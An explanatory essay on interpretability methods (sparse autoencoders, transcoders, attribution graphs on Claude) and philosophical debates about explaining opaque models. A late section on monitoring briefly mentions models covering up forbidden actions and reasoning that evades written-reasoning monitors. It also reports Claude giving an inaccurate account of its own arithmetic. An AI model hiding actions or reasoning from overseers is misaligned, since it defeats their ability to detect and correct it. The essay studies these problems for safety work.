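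A later layer can still detect a single concept. If an active unit has the value 1, the layer can detect a cat by adding units 1 and 2, subtracting 1 and replacing a negative result with zero. The result is 1 for a cat and 0 for a chair or bread alone. But if a text mentions both a chair and bread, units 1 and 2 are both active, and the result is 1 even though there is no cat. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are present at once.

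### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that searches for these combinations. It turns the activity *y* of a layer's units into a much longer list of learned features, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original activity from that list. A simple version minimises

$$\lVert y-\hat y\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i a_i$$

where *ŷ* is the rebuilt activity and the *a*<sub>*i*</sub> are the strengths of the features, which can't be negative. The second term penalises active features. In the example, the autoencoder could describe a cat with one feature for unit 1 and another for unit 2, at a cost of 2λ. A single feature for the pair costs only λ, so training favours the feature that corresponds to a concept.

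People name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the tokens it makes more likely. A good name does not show that the model has learned the concept, because even a network with random weights preserves some of the patterns in its input, and an autoencoder can learn those patterns.

Features from an autoencoder are also awkward for tracing circuits. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that each feature combines very many units, each with its own nonlinear response. The effect of one feature on a feature in a later layer therefore passes through thousands of small nonlinear steps. Their alternative is the transcoder, which takes an MLP layer's input and predicts its output. It can replace the whole layer, which removes the nonlinear steps from the path between features.

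Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature can contribute to the output of its own MLP layer and all later ones. This shortens the paths from input to output, which averaged 2.3 steps in one comparison, compared with 3.7 for ordinary transcoders. But the shorter paths may leave out steps the model performs. For a prompt about Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly strengthening each other from layer to layer, while the cross-layer version merged these steps into one.

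The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active for an average token. Its reconstruction error was 21.7%. When transcoders replaced the MLP layers of a smaller research model with 18 layers, the most likely next token stayed the same in about half of the test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or that were very easy for it.

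### Building an attribution graph

A replacement that changes half of the answers cannot explain a particular answer, so the researchers correct it separately for every prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between each MLP layer's real output and the transcoder's prediction, and add these differences back as error terms. They also reuse that run's attention patterns, which determine how much each position takes from earlier ones, and the numbers the model used to rescale its activity.

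The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original model because its error terms contain whatever the features missed. The outputs would match even if the features were useless, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way.

With everything else held fixed, the input to each feature is a weighted sum, like the total on the lender's scorecard. The attribution graph has a node for each active feature, each token of the prompt, each error term and each likely output. An arrow from source *s* to target *t* has the strength

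$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where *a*<sub>*s*</sub> is the activity of the source and *w* is the weight of its connection to the target on this prompt. Suppose that a feature for Texas receives these contributions:

| Source | Activity | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature for Dallas | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Feature for "state" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Error term | – | – | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 4 |

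The contributions add up to the total, so they satisfy completeness with a reference of zero for every source. An eighth of the total comes from the error term. Nobody can trace that part further back, because error terms have no incoming arrows.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A program therefore adds up the strength of all the paths from each node to the output and removes the weakest nodes and arrows. The default setting removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. The researchers then group similar features by hand. For example, they may group three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts if all three matter only because the word starts with a D. The diagrams in the two papers show these groups.

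### Changing features in the original model

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on Claude itself. Claude answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce the answer. The graph also shows a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

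The researchers tested this by ablating learned features instead of inputs. They usually pushed the activity of a group of features below zero instead of only to zero. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". The word "Dallas" was still in the prompt, so the change must have come from the intermediate step.

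A model's answer can depend on an intermediate step that no word in the input names. In another prompt, a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has high blood pressure, abdominal pain and abnormal liver tests, and Claude suggests asking about visual disturbances. The graph contained features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never mentions. When the researchers suppressed these features, Claude suggested asking about loss of appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem. A list of the important symptoms would not have shown that pre-eclampsia connected them to Claude's original suggestion.

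These tests are less strict than they sound. The method holds activity fixed up to a chosen layer, so some effects before that layer match the graph automatically, as Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers usually tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. They also changed whole groups of features and mostly checked whether the effects went in the expected direction. However, they chose the names and groups before measuring the effects, and the procedure does not fix Claude's answers in advance.

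Ameisen and colleagues also checked the graphs more systematically in the 18-layer model. For pairs of features, the influence that the graph predicted had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second feature of removing the first. One layer after a change, the replacement model and the original responded in broadly similar ways, but the differences grew over later layers, and the predicted size of an effect became especially unreliable. A graph that describes single steps well can therefore still be a poor guide to a long chain of them.

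### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good test because the researchers could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plot when each feature was active. For 36 + 59, the graph shows several paths working in parallel. One path estimates the size of the result. Its features for adding something near 57, and for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, lead to a feature for a sum near 92. Another path uses only the last digits. Its feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

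The estimate of 92 and the last digit 5 together give 95. Numbers that end in 5 are 10 apart, so an estimate less than 5 away from the right answer is enough to identify it. Here, 92 is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85. No step has to carry a 1, because the estimate already includes it.

The features for pairs of digits are like entries in a memorised table, and simple arithmetic shows why the network needs such a step. Suppose that one rectifier unit tried to detect every sum of 5 directly. It receives *p*(*x*) from the first number and *q*(*y*) from the second, and is active when their total is above zero. It must be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But

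$$[p(1)+q(4)]+[p(2)+q(3)]=[p(1)+q(3)]+[p(2)+q(4)]$$

If both brackets on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be too. The unit would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which do not add up to 5. A network therefore first needs features for narrower combinations, which a later layer can merge into a feature for the sum.

When the researchers suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, Claude confidently answered 98, as one would expect if the last-digit path had added 9 to 9. But suppressing the feature for 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 expected by the same reasoning, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the numbers. The results support a separate path for the last digit without fully explaining how that path responds to interference.

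Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had reached 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1, then added the tens". The graph for this longer prompt contained the same features as before and no such procedure. The features for a sum near 92 also stayed active when the researchers suppressed the last-digit path. In the written method, the tens depend on the ones, so these features should have depended on that path. This result is better evidence against Claude's account than the answer 98, which carrying the 1 in 39 + 59 would also give.

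Claude's explanation describes a correct way to add, and Claude probably learned to write such explanations from people's descriptions of arithmetic. It learned to add through a separate process, as training adjusted its parameters to predict text, so its explanation may not match the method it uses. A model's plausible explanation of an answer therefore may not describe how the model produced it.

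The feature for 6 plus 9 is also active in texts that contain no sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps Claude predict the year 1995. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Claude uses the same internal step for citations and arithmetic problems, even though their words have little in common.

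### Where the method fails

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged this themselves, without a fixed test for what counts as satisfying. The published examples are successes, and even these explain only a small part of what the model does. The examples show that Claude sometimes takes certain steps, but not how often. For example, the team found features for a planned rhyme before the line began in only about half of the poems they examined.

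Attention causes many of the failures. When Claude had to choose the year in which the Second World War ended from three options, the graph traced its answer, "B", to a feature that responds to text following the label "(B)" and was active on the correct answer. The graph did not show how Claude recognised 1945 as the right year, because that information affected where the model attended, and the method holds attention fixed.

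Error terms can also hide most of how a model reaches its answer. The researchers gave Claude a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Claude refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the features for refusing. The transcoder had probably learned little about such unusual text.

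The graph leaves out inactive features. When asked which sport Michael Batkin, an unknown person, plays, Claude responds that it can't tell. Features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar people such as Michael Jordan suppress them. An explanation of an answer about Jordan therefore has to include the suppressed features, even though they are inactive. The researchers found them by comparing the two names. Heatmaps had the same difficulty showing the effect of an absent watermark.

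A feature may also be narrower than the concept people have in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. Larger transcoders reduced the error but made the features narrower still, which can make the explanation harder to read. Grouping features by hand helps, but someone has to decide which differences between them to ignore.

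Researchers can mislabel a feature even in arithmetic. Working only from examples of text, the team thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented 6 plus 9. They could see the error only in the plot of all 10,000 sums, and no such plot exists for concepts like harm or deception. Anthropic has publicly released the tracing tools, and Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues have since published replications and extensions with researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode.

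### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even if the method had no errors and explained every prompt, more than one circuit might fit. One example is a small network that computes exclusive-or with two pairs of units. The first pair computes *a* − *b* and *b* − *a*, as in the two-unit network, and contributes half of their sum. In the second pair, one unit computes *a* + *b* and the other computes *a* + *b* − 1, and both again replace negative results with zero. This pair contributes half of the first unit's value minus the second's full value.

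| *a* | *b* | First pair contributes | Second pair contributes | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the network answers "yes" whenever the output is above 0.25, either pair alone gives the right answer every time. The first pair suggests the rule "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*", and the second suggests "at least one, but not both". A researcher who accepts the first circuit that reproduces the behaviour could find either pair.

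Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for multiple explanations of the same behaviour in trained networks small enough to search completely. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed exclusive-or perfectly. They found many circuits within it that reproduced its behaviour without error, and several consistent ways to interpret the units in a single circuit.

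They also started with two possible algorithms and searched the network for each. To test a match, they changed an intermediate step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network and checked whether the two outputs still agreed. Both algorithms passed perfectly, each in several places. So when an explanation passes a test by intervention, as the Texas features did, other explanations might pass too.

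How much this matters depends partly on when two explanations count as different. In the first pair above, one can read either an active or an *inactive* unit as "yes". With the second reading, the units stand for "*b*, or not *a*" and "*a*, or not *b*", and the network answers "yes" unless both hold. The two readings describe the same logic, and many people would not mind having both. Méloux and colleagues count explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms for the same behaviour, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

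Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies to their result. One can accept more than one explanation, as long as each correctly predicts the model's behaviour or allows people to control it. Philosophers of science often accept several explanations of one event because the explanations serve different purposes, but Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept the purpose the same. Those who think understanding requires a single explanation could adopt stricter criteria or require an explanation to pass several kinds of test.

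Attribution graphs avoid part of the problem because they start with everything that is active. In the example, a graph would include both pairs of units, each contributing half of the output. But pruning the graph can mistakenly remove one of the pairs. The transcoder adds another choice, since different sets of features may reconstruct the same activity about equally well. According to Astral Codex Ten, teams that mapped the same model's features reported different results.

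Training on four cases also constrains a network very little. A language model must handle far more varied inputs, which could rule out many of the alternatives, but it also has vastly more possible circuits. Nobody can search them all to find out which effect is larger.

### Taking another look at single units

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, argued that the units themselves had been easier to understand all along. One well-known unit in an early image model seems to mix unrelated things because it responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a pointed, V-shaped outline. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that the unit also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes lower its activity.

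In 2023, Cammarata tried to interpret the 307,200 units of GPT-2 XL, an early language model, and succeeded with only 1.7%. Using newer AI tools, he estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of these units have one main meaning, as Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports. For Qwen3-32B, a newer and larger model, a preliminary audit put the share at about 90%, counting the two directions of each unit's activity separately.

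The audits used different models and tools, so these percentages do not measure the same thing, and Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *I Can See Everything* (2026) against comparing 1.7% directly with 90%. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose. A broad enough description can cover almost any list of examples. A stricter test would be to use the description to predict the unit's activity on new inputs, including inputs where it should stay inactive.

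If Cammarata is right, researchers could build circuits from the model's own units instead of training a replacement that might work differently, which would remove one source of rival explanations. But in Ameisen and colleagues' tests, transcoder features were much easier to interpret than units, and naming a unit does not explain what it does in combination with others. Even if 70% of units had a single main meaning, more than 90,000 units in GPT-2 XL would not.

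### From complete accounts to monitoring

Google DeepMind's team had already given up on fully reverse-engineering models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which it published in December 2025, describes a move towards solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gives an example from Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could detect that it was being tested. A simple difference between the model's internal activity on two kinds of text was useful in that work, even though the researchers had nothing close to a full explanation of the mechanism.

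Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 reports preliminary evidence that a feature's connections to later parts of the model help predict whether changing the feature will change the model's behaviour. This is useful because a feature's name usually comes from the texts that activate it, which may reveal little about its effects. The June edition describes a sparse autoencoder that works with averages over a whole conversation turn instead of single tokens.

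On 3 December 2026, the team announced a broader change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team's main goal had been to fully understand the mechanisms in neural networks, which Lindsey writes has proven difficult. It now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. It wants to detect misaligned behaviour that does not appear in a model's written reasoning, and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour after it happens.

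Written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Claude's wrong explanation in the addition example was harmless, but an investigator who wants to know why a model tried to cover up a forbidden action can't rely on the model's own explanation.

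According to Lindsey, translating a model's internal activity directly into text is proving easier than fully explaining its mechanisms. Investigators could read the translation instead of spending hours studying a graph. But a translation can be fluent and wrong, so researchers still need to change the activity it describes and check whether the model behaves as expected. Anthropic already bases some monitors for deployed models on such tools, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

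## Whether such models can be explained at all

Most of the methods described so far give only partial accounts of what a network computes, and some of those accounts are wrong. Some researchers would therefore replace opaque models with readable ones. Others would keep the opaque models, either because they think thorough testing is enough or because they think the most important missing evidence lies outside the model.

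### Replacing opaque models with readable ones

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should make decisions about parole or medical care with models they can understand. She uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the opaque one. If the simpler model matched the opaque one on every input, people could use it instead. If it matches in only 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, and the user can't tell which those are.

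Even a formula that closely matches a model's outputs can misidentify the variables the model uses. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear formula that included race to its scores, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin considers it entirely possible that COMPAS uses only age and criminal history. A formula could still reproduce its scores partly through race, because race is correlated with both.

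This argument works against explanations that imitate the model, but not all explanations do. A counterfactual explanation, such as "With this much less debt, you would have been accepted," describes one change to one application, and the lender can check it by running the model again. Rudin replies that the smallest useful change differs from person to person, and that a judge often has to combine a score with facts the model never received. COMPAS, for example, doesn't use the seriousness of the current crime. A list of counterfactuals wouldn't reveal this omission, and a judge who doesn't know about it can't correct for it.

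For tables of meaningful variables, she says, readable models usually aren't much less accurate than unreadable ones, so her proposal would usually sacrifice little accuracy. Her main example is a list of rules that predicts an arrest within two years for three groups: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks enter 1% of those facts wrongly, 73% of the forms will contain at least one error.

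An algorithm found these rules by minimising

$$\text{share of cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. A list of three rules that is wrong 34% of the time scores 0.37, so it beats a list of ten rules that is wrong 30% of the time and scores 0.40.

But COMPAS is a poor benchmark for this test, because experts designed it without machine learning, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it. Matching it shows that courts don't need a secret model, but not whether deep networks have an advantage. Rudin also cites studies in which standard machine learning and readable models predicted new arrests about equally well. In her own work on failures in New York's power grid, the methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Readable models then helped the team find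 errors in the data, and the most accurate models in the end were simple.

This is fairly good evidence for tabular data. But when the recorded variables only weakly predict the outcome, as may be true of future arrests, every method will reach the same modest accuracy. So the result might not carry over to outcomes that depend on complicated interactions among variables.

Rudin says that image models can have "some forms of interpretability" without losing accuracy. The retinal studies support a weak version of this claim. The BagNet did about as well as an unrestricted network, but it did not show what makes a patch of the optic disc look male. The regression on 42 named measurements can be read in full and appears to be clearly less accurate than the networks, although these studies didn't test both on the same eyes. How much accuracy is lost therefore depends on how much of a model people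 must be able to understand for it to count as interpretable. Rudin deliberately leaves that standard to each field, which makes her claim about images hard to refute.

She suggests a law that would forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. These reports would at least provide the comparisons that are missing for images.

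### Which properties make a network opaque

Søgaard calls a network inference-opaque if experts who inspect it can't say why, in general, it turns a given input into a given output, and training-opaque if they can't say how the training data led to its parameters. To find where the opacity comes from, he takes a model that is easy to understand and adds five common properties of deep networks to it, one at a time.

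| Property | What it means | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Very many parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity | Calculations with continuous quantities | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Effects that change with the input | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Internal units with no assigned meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality | Learning from small batches in a particular order | No | Yes, unless every order gives the same model |

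A model's size makes its inferences opaque, as the earlier example of a million nested rules showed, but its training doesn't have to be opaque. In a simple spam filter, each parameter might be the share of spam e-mails that contain a certain word. Even if the filter has a million parameters, anyone can recalculate any one of them from the data.

Continuity doesn't make a small model hard to understand, since a rule about everyone above a certain height and age is easy to follow. Nonlinearity doesn't either. Suppose one step triples any number above 30 and adds 4, and the next quadruples any result above 15 and adds 3. An input of 10 stays 10, 20 becomes 83, and 40 becomes 499. A chain of a thousand such steps would be very hard to follow, but Søgaard attributes that difficulty to its length.

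He treats instrumentality the same way. Physicists calculate momentum from mass and velocity, and mass is the product of volume and density. An internal unit that combines two inputs is no more mysterious than mass.

Incremental training affects only the second kind of opacity, the difficulty of explaining how a network got its parameter values. Training may adjust both parameters of a two-parameter network after each of a million examples, and a different order of examples could produce different values. This history isn't needed to understand how the finished network works, because it would compute the same outputs if the same two values had been set by chance before any training.

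Søgaard says he has found no small model with opaque inferences, whatever its other properties. This is his answer to the possible objection that deep networks are hard to understand because they have all five properties at once. He doesn't claim to have proved that size is the only cause.

Søgaard's treatment of instrumentality is the least convincing part of his argument. Mass is easy to accept as a combined variable because physicists already have a word and a theory for it, but the features that reveal sex in a retinal image had neither. Søgaard could reply that such a feature combines very many pixels, so size is again the problem. But "size" would then mean the complexity of a single feature as well as the number of parameters, and making the network smaller may not give us a word for the feature.

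As for reducing inference-opacity, he proposes replacing the network with a smaller approximation that minimises

$$\sum_i \ell(\hat y_i, y_i) + \lambda\,\lVert\theta\rVert_0$$

Here *y*<sub>*i*</sub> is the network's output for case *i*, *ŷ*<sub>*i*</sub> is the approximation's output, ℓ measures how much they disagree, and the last term counts the approximation's nonzero parameters. The formula behind Rudin's list of rules is almost the same, but it compares the simple model with what really happened rather than with the network, because she wants to replace the opaque model and he wants to summarise it.

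A shorter summary of a model leaves more out. Researchers can often remove 95% of a network's parameters with little loss of accuracy, but a network that began with a million would still have 50,000. Heatmaps are simple enough to grasp but often unreliable. More encouragingly, small networks can sometimes closely imitate much larger ones.

Training-opacity is harder to reduce. Søgaard estimates that a summary of the training history has to cover at least *m* × *n*² interactions for a model with *n* parameters trained on *m* batches of data, or 10<sup>18</sup> if there are a million of each. One could instead try to predict the final parameters from, say, 20 facts about the data set, which leaves 20 million relationships to describe for a million parameters. This skips the training history, and the resulting model may still be too large to understand.

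### Discoveries without concepts

Søgaard compares his two kinds of opacity with a distinction that Florian Boge, a philosopher of science, draws between how a network learns and what it has learned. What it has learned matters more to scientists who hope to discover something. According to Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), Boge holds that scientists can learn about the world from a network only if they know what the inputs and outputs mean, establish what the trained network represents, and connect that to a mechanism in the world.

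Unsupervised models are especially hard to explain because they have no labels to give their outputs a meaning. Suppose such a model marks a group of particle collisions as unlike all the others. Physicists can interpret the result if some theory predicts collisions of that kind. Otherwise, they may have a repeatable finding but no concept to describe it. New concepts can take a long time to develop, as Michael Faraday's idea of magnetic lines of force did, at about two decades.

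Researchers in the retinal studies eventually found differences they could measure, so the gap can narrow. But they knew they were looking for differences between men and women. With an unsupervised model, they wouldn't have had a known distinction to guide their search.

Beisbart discusses an apparent counterexample that does little to resolve Boge's worry. In 2023, Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the movements of planets and other bodies in the solar system. A program that searches for formulas then found Newton's law of gravitation in the network. However, the team had designed the network to represent forces between pairs of bodies, and had built in two of Newton's other laws. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". The study shows that people can recover a law from a network when they already have the right concepts.

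Beisbart agrees with much of Boge's argument but thinks that a network's parameters may contain explanatory information about the world even if nobody has found it yet. He also requires that the network use that information to produce its output, and a probe can't show whether it does.

### The search for a smallest sufficient set

One kind of explanation can be defined exactly without new concepts. A set of input variables is sufficient for an output if fixing them at their present values guarantees that output, whatever values the other variables take. The smallest such set is the most useful. When *a* and *b* are both 1, either one alone is sufficient for max(*a*, *b*) to be 1, but both are needed to guarantee that min(*a*, *b*) is 1. The definition therefore handles both of these cases, which mislead people who remove one variable at a time.

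Suppose a lender asks four yes-or-no questions. A "yes" is worth 5, 4, 2 and 1 points respectively, and the pass mark is 6. An applicant who answers "yes" to all four gets 12 points. No single answer guarantees acceptance, but the first and fourth together guarantee 6 points, and so do the second and third. These two pairs have no question in common, yet each is a complete and correct reason for the acceptance, so even a perfect explanation method would have to choose between them.

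For a linear model like this one, finding a smallest set is easy. One sorts the variables by how strongly they support the decision, and adds them from the top until the rest can't reverse it. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, worked out how hard this and related tasks are for other models with yes-or-no inputs:

| Task | Linear models | Decision trees | Rectifier networks |
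|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest change that reverses the output | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Check whether a given set is sufficient | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Find a smallest sufficient set | Fast | Hard | Harder still |

"Fast" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means a fast method for the task would also give fast methods for thousands of well-known problems, none of which has a known fast method. Most computer scientists believe no such methods exist.

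Neural networks are hard to explain because they can represent any logical formula. A rectifier unit computes "not *x*" as max(0, 1 − *x*), and "*x* and *y*" as max(0, *x* + *y* − 1). If a network is built from a formula that is false for one known input, the empty set of variables is sufficient for that output only if the formula is false for every input. A fast way to check sufficiency would therefore show whether any given formula can be true, which is the standard example of a hard problem.

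Finding the smallest set requires searching through sets and solving a problem of this kind for each. The search would probably still be hard for a computer that could solve the standard hard problems instantly.

Some explanation tasks are harder for linear models than for other models. Counting how many combinations of values for the remaining variables lead to acceptance is fast for decision trees but hard for linear models, although fast methods can approximate the count.

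A question about all applicants can also be harder than a question about one. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that checking whether a set of variables is sufficient in every case is hard even for a linear model. Suppose the last question on a scorecard is worth half a point. The other variables always settle the decision unless some combination of them falls short of the pass mark by half a point or less. Ruling this out requires checking whether any selection from a list of numbers adds up to roughly a given total, which is another standard hard problem.

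These results concern the worst case, so they imply that every method will be too slow for some networks, but a hospital's network may not be one of them. Finding Rudin's best list of rules is also hard in the worst case, but it took less than a minute for the Broward County data. Barceló and colleagues call for a finer analysis that identifies what makes a model hard to explain in practice.

The results are also about exact answers. Many users would accept a set that preserves the output in 99% of cases. They can test a proposed set by sampling, though they may miss rare exceptions. For photographs, the exact definition may be too strict to be useful, because a sufficient set of pixels has to guarantee the output even when random noise replaces all the others. Such a set might include most of the picture.

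A fast calculation also doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand the result. A computer could quickly find a smallest sufficient set for a linear model with a million variables, but that set might contain 400,000 variables. Søgaard would call that model opaque, but it is among the easiest to explain by the measure in the table. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their measure captures what people mean by understanding.

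### Whether good performance is enough

The philosophers Alex John London (2019) and Maya Krishnan (2020) argue that validated performance can justify using a model that nobody can explain. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. People who demand an explanation often want something else, such as reliability or fairness, and it may be possible to test for that directly. A hospital could adjust a threshold in its X-ray models to even out false alarms between racial groups without explaining how the models work.

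Søgaard adds that the alternative to a network is often a person, who is no easier to inspect. He imagines a doctor whose patients with sleep apnoea have all had bushy eyebrows. She may diagnose the condition partly from eyebrows without realising it. Asking her won't show whether she does, because people are unreliable judges of their own reasons. With a network, one can at least print out every step of the computation, or edit the eyebrows in a photograph and see whether the network's output changes.

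Relying on performance is risky because a test covers only the conditions in which someone ran it. The COVID-19 classifier looked accurate overall but raised many false alarms on one collection, and the simplest anomaly detector got much worse when the photographs became smoother. A model that relies on a shortcut may stop working when a hospital buys a new scanner, which wouldn't affect how well aspirin works.

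However, explanations are not obviously better at catching such failures. BiLRP highlighted the text on the COVID-19 X-rays, but heatmaps did poorly in the tests with planted shortcuts. Testing the COVID-19 classifier separately on each collection revealed the problem without any explanation, though someone had to think of running that test. It seems sensible to use explanations to decide what to test, and to trust the test results more than the explanations.

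### Deep Patient and the evidence outside the model

Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, thinks scientists can learn about the world from a model they don't understand. The usual obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to its subject.

She begins with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which is simple enough to run with coins on a chessboard. Two kinds of coin represent two groups of people. A coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind, and after enough moves the board is segregated. The model showed that mild preferences could segregate a city. Finding out whether they do so in real cities requires evidence about why people move house, which even a full understanding of the model can't provide.

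Her main example is Deep Patient, which Miotto and colleagues built in 2016 at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group. They trained an unsupervised network on the electronic records of more than 700,000 patients to turn each patient's record into a more compact embedding, not specific to any one disease. They used the embeddings to predict 78 medical problems, including schizophrenia, severe diabetes and several cancers. They tested the predictions on 76,214 patients, each with at least ten records from 1980 to 2013 and a new diagnosis in 2014.

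Sullivan reports that predictive accuracy, which she defines as the share of all predictions that were correct, rose by 15%. This is a weak measure here because most patients develop only a few of the 78 problems in a year, so a model that always predicted "no" would also be right most of the time.

Deep Patient did badly at predicting diabetes without complications, which should have been easy. Its developers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so one can learn little about a patient from the fact that they were tested. Sullivan infers that the model partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests.

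Sullivan compares Deep Patient with two other networks that she considers equally opaque, in order to separate opacity from link uncertainty. One recognises skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the network's results fit existing knowledge, at least for the mostly white patients in its training data. The other predicts sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given two people of the same sex, one gay and one straight, it told them apart in 91% of cases for men and 83% for women. Its developers said this supported a theory about hormones before birth, but many of the cues it used came from grooming and how people pose. Sullivan concludes that the three networks differ in how much they help us understand because the outside evidence differs.

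Sullivan's comparison is good evidence that the link matters, but it can't show that opacity doesn't matter, because opacity stays the same throughout. The link is also hard to judge without knowing what the network relies on. People could dismiss the hormone theory partly because they knew that the network used grooming. Sullivan accepts that scientists need this much knowledge and thinks that heatmaps and similar methods can provide it, which is optimistic given how often heatmaps mislead.

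Suppose tracing Deep Patient's inputs showed that frequent blood-sugar tests raised a patient's predicted risk of diabetes. The hospital would learn that the prediction depends on its doctors' habits and might fail if they changed their testing policy. But blood-sugar tests don't cause diabetes, so the hospital still wouldn't know why the patient became ill. To find out, Sullivan recommends clinical trials or studies that follow patients over time, using the model to help decide what to look for.

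Beisbart is less optimistic. He argues that to understand why something happened, scientists need an explanation that contains something like a law, a cause or a mechanism. They also need good reasons to accept that explanation, and the ability to work out what would have happened in other circumstances. Someone who has only trained and run a network has no such explanation, even if its prediction is correct.

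Beisbart's example is a set of 32 networks that predict the weather almost as well as one of the best conventional forecasts, though their developers used hardly any meteorology. A conventional forecast may be just as hard to follow step by step, but its programmers built the laws of fluid motion into it. Nobody knows whether the networks contain anything comparable. Beisbart therefore thinks strong evidence for the link isn't enough, because a network could track real correlations very accurately and still contain no explanation. For Deep Patient, he says, researchers should at least find out which inputs were decisive.

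He does accept that people can learn about causes by running a model repeatedly. Knüsel and Baumberger (2020) used a random forest that reproduced the observed global warming only when its inputs included human influence on the climate. This suggests that human influence is one of the causes. But the inference is safe only if removing that input doesn't also remove information about another cause, and scientists must already know a good deal about the climate to be sure of that.

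### What the parties mean by "explain"

Some of these disagreements arise because "explain" has several meanings. Even Rudin's list of rules, which anyone can read, gives only some kinds of explanation when it predicts, for example, that a 19-year-old man with no earlier offences will be arrested.

| Meaning of "explain" | Answer for this man | Where the demand comes up |
|---|---|---|
| Name the decisive inputs | His age and sex | Attribution methods, smallest sufficient sets |
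| Predict what a change would do | At 21, with the same record, the prediction would be "no arrest" | Counterfactuals, smallest changes |
| Describe the mechanism | The first rule applies to men aged 18 to 20 | Rudin, circuit tracing |
| Justify the decision | The rules don't say | Krishnan, London, the courts |

The last row requires evidence and argument from outside the model. A court would have to know how often the prediction is right and decide whether it is fair to count a man's age and sex against him. Readable rules make that debate easier, as Rudin says, but they don't settle whether the prediction is accurate or fair.

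Boge, Sullivan and Beisbart mostly ask why the predicted event happens. The list of rules doesn't explain why young men are arrested more often, although there is nothing left to discover about how the list works.

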